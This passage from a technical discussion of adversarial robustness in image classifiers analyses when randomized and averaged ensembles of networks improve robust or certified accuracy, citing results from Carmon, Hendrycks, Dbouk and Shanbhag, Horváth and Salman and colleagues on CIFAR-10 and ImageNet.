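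In 2019, Carmon and colleagues' network, trained with unlabelled data, had 62.5% robust accuracy, and Hendrycks and colleagues' pre-trained network had 57.4%. By Dbouk and Shanbhag's theorem for two-member ensembles, choosing between these networks at random, without adding noise, helps only if the share of images on which an attacker can fool each network, but not both with the same change, is greater than the 5.1-percentage-point difference in their accuracy.

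An attacker can fool the better network on 37.5% of images, and P must include at least one in seven of these for a random choice between the two networks to help. If a single change can fool both networks on 90% of these images, P is at most 3.75 points and choosing at random lowers robust accuracy. If P is 10 points, choosing each network with equal probability raises robust accuracy from 62.5% to about 65%. Later tests used stronger attacks, with different methods and images for the two networks. Under those attacks, P would have to exceed 6.6 points for the random choice to help.

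The defender could also train a second network with unlabelled data. If the two networks were equally robust, any P above zero would help. A mixed pair is better than two networks of the same kind only if its P is more than 5.1 points higher.

A stability-trained network would probably make such a mixture less robust. It relies on noise and a vote at prediction time, and without them its risk at the usual ℓ∞ budget may be close to 1. Choosing between it and Carmon and colleagues' network with equal probability would then give a risk of at least 0.5, compared with 0.375 for Carmon and colleagues' network alone. Adding it as a third member would also break Dbouk and Shanbhag's rule of thumb, which limits the third member's risk to 1.5 times the second's, or 0.64 in this case.

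The three routes are easier to combine under smoothing, as long as every member of the ensemble has trained on noise of the same σ. Suitable members include a network trained with Carmon and colleagues' stability form of self-training and one pre-trained and then fine-tuned on noisy images. A network trained only against small ℓ∞ changes is unsuitable because it may misclassify most of the noisy copies.

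The members also need to be fairly close in strength. In the two-class model, suppose two members' margins vary equally under noise and have means m₁ and m₂, with m₁ the larger. Their average has a larger certified radius than the better member if

m₂ / m₁ > 2 · √( (1 + ρ)/2 ) − 1

The weaker member needs at least 73% of the better one's radius on that image if the correlation is 0.5, and at least 90% if it is 0.8. Networks trained with different methods may also produce scores on different scales, and the one with the largest scores then dominates a plain average. Rescaling the scores or averaging probabilities would reduce this problem.

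Horváth and colleagues ran the closest experiment to such a mixture. They averaged networks trained with different losses on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25:

| Members | Average certified radius | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 0.542 | 74.4% | 56.2% | 48.0% |
| MACER | 0.518 | 77.8% | 52.6% | 39.0% |
| Consistency | 0.546 | 75.2% | 57.0% | 46.6% |
| SmoothAdv and consistency | 0.572 | 75.6% | 59.8% | 50.6% |
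| All three | 0.567 | 78.4% | 58.8% | 48.0% |

An ensemble of the two strongest networks gained 5% over the better one alone. Adding MACER raised clean accuracy by almost three points but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.75 by about as much, which matches MACER's own strengths and weaknesses. Horváth and colleagues say that mixing methods helps much less than combining similar networks, but they compare two or three networks trained with different methods against larger ensembles of similar ones. Ten consistency-trained networks gained 7% at this noise level, so 5% from two differently trained networks is quite good.

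Their ImageNet results show that an ensemble with uneven members can lose certified accuracy at some radii. They averaged three SmoothAdv networks trained against attacks of different sizes. The average certified radius rose from 1.011 for the best member to 1.065, but certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 38.6% to 36.0%, because one member certified only 30.8% at that radius.

Combining four denoisers with one existing classifier worked better, raising the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.378 to 0.445 and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 36.8% to 45.8%. The defender needs no additional classifiers, but each noisy copy must pass through all four denoisers and then the classifier. The denoisers were fairly weak, so the gain may be smaller with a modern diffusion model.

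None of these ensembles combines the three routes. The most promising pair is probably two of Salman and colleagues' networks, one with pre-training and one with pseudo-labels. Their best certified accuracies are within two points of each other at every reported radius, so neither should lower the ensemble's accuracy much. But both were trained with SmoothAdv, and Horváth and colleagues' ensembles of ten SmoothAdv networks raised the average radius by only 1% to 6% on CIFAR-10. The two networks may also learn similar features, which would keep their correlation high. A useful experiment would compare an ensemble of one network of each kind with an ensemble of two of the same kind, using the same σ and the same number of network runs.
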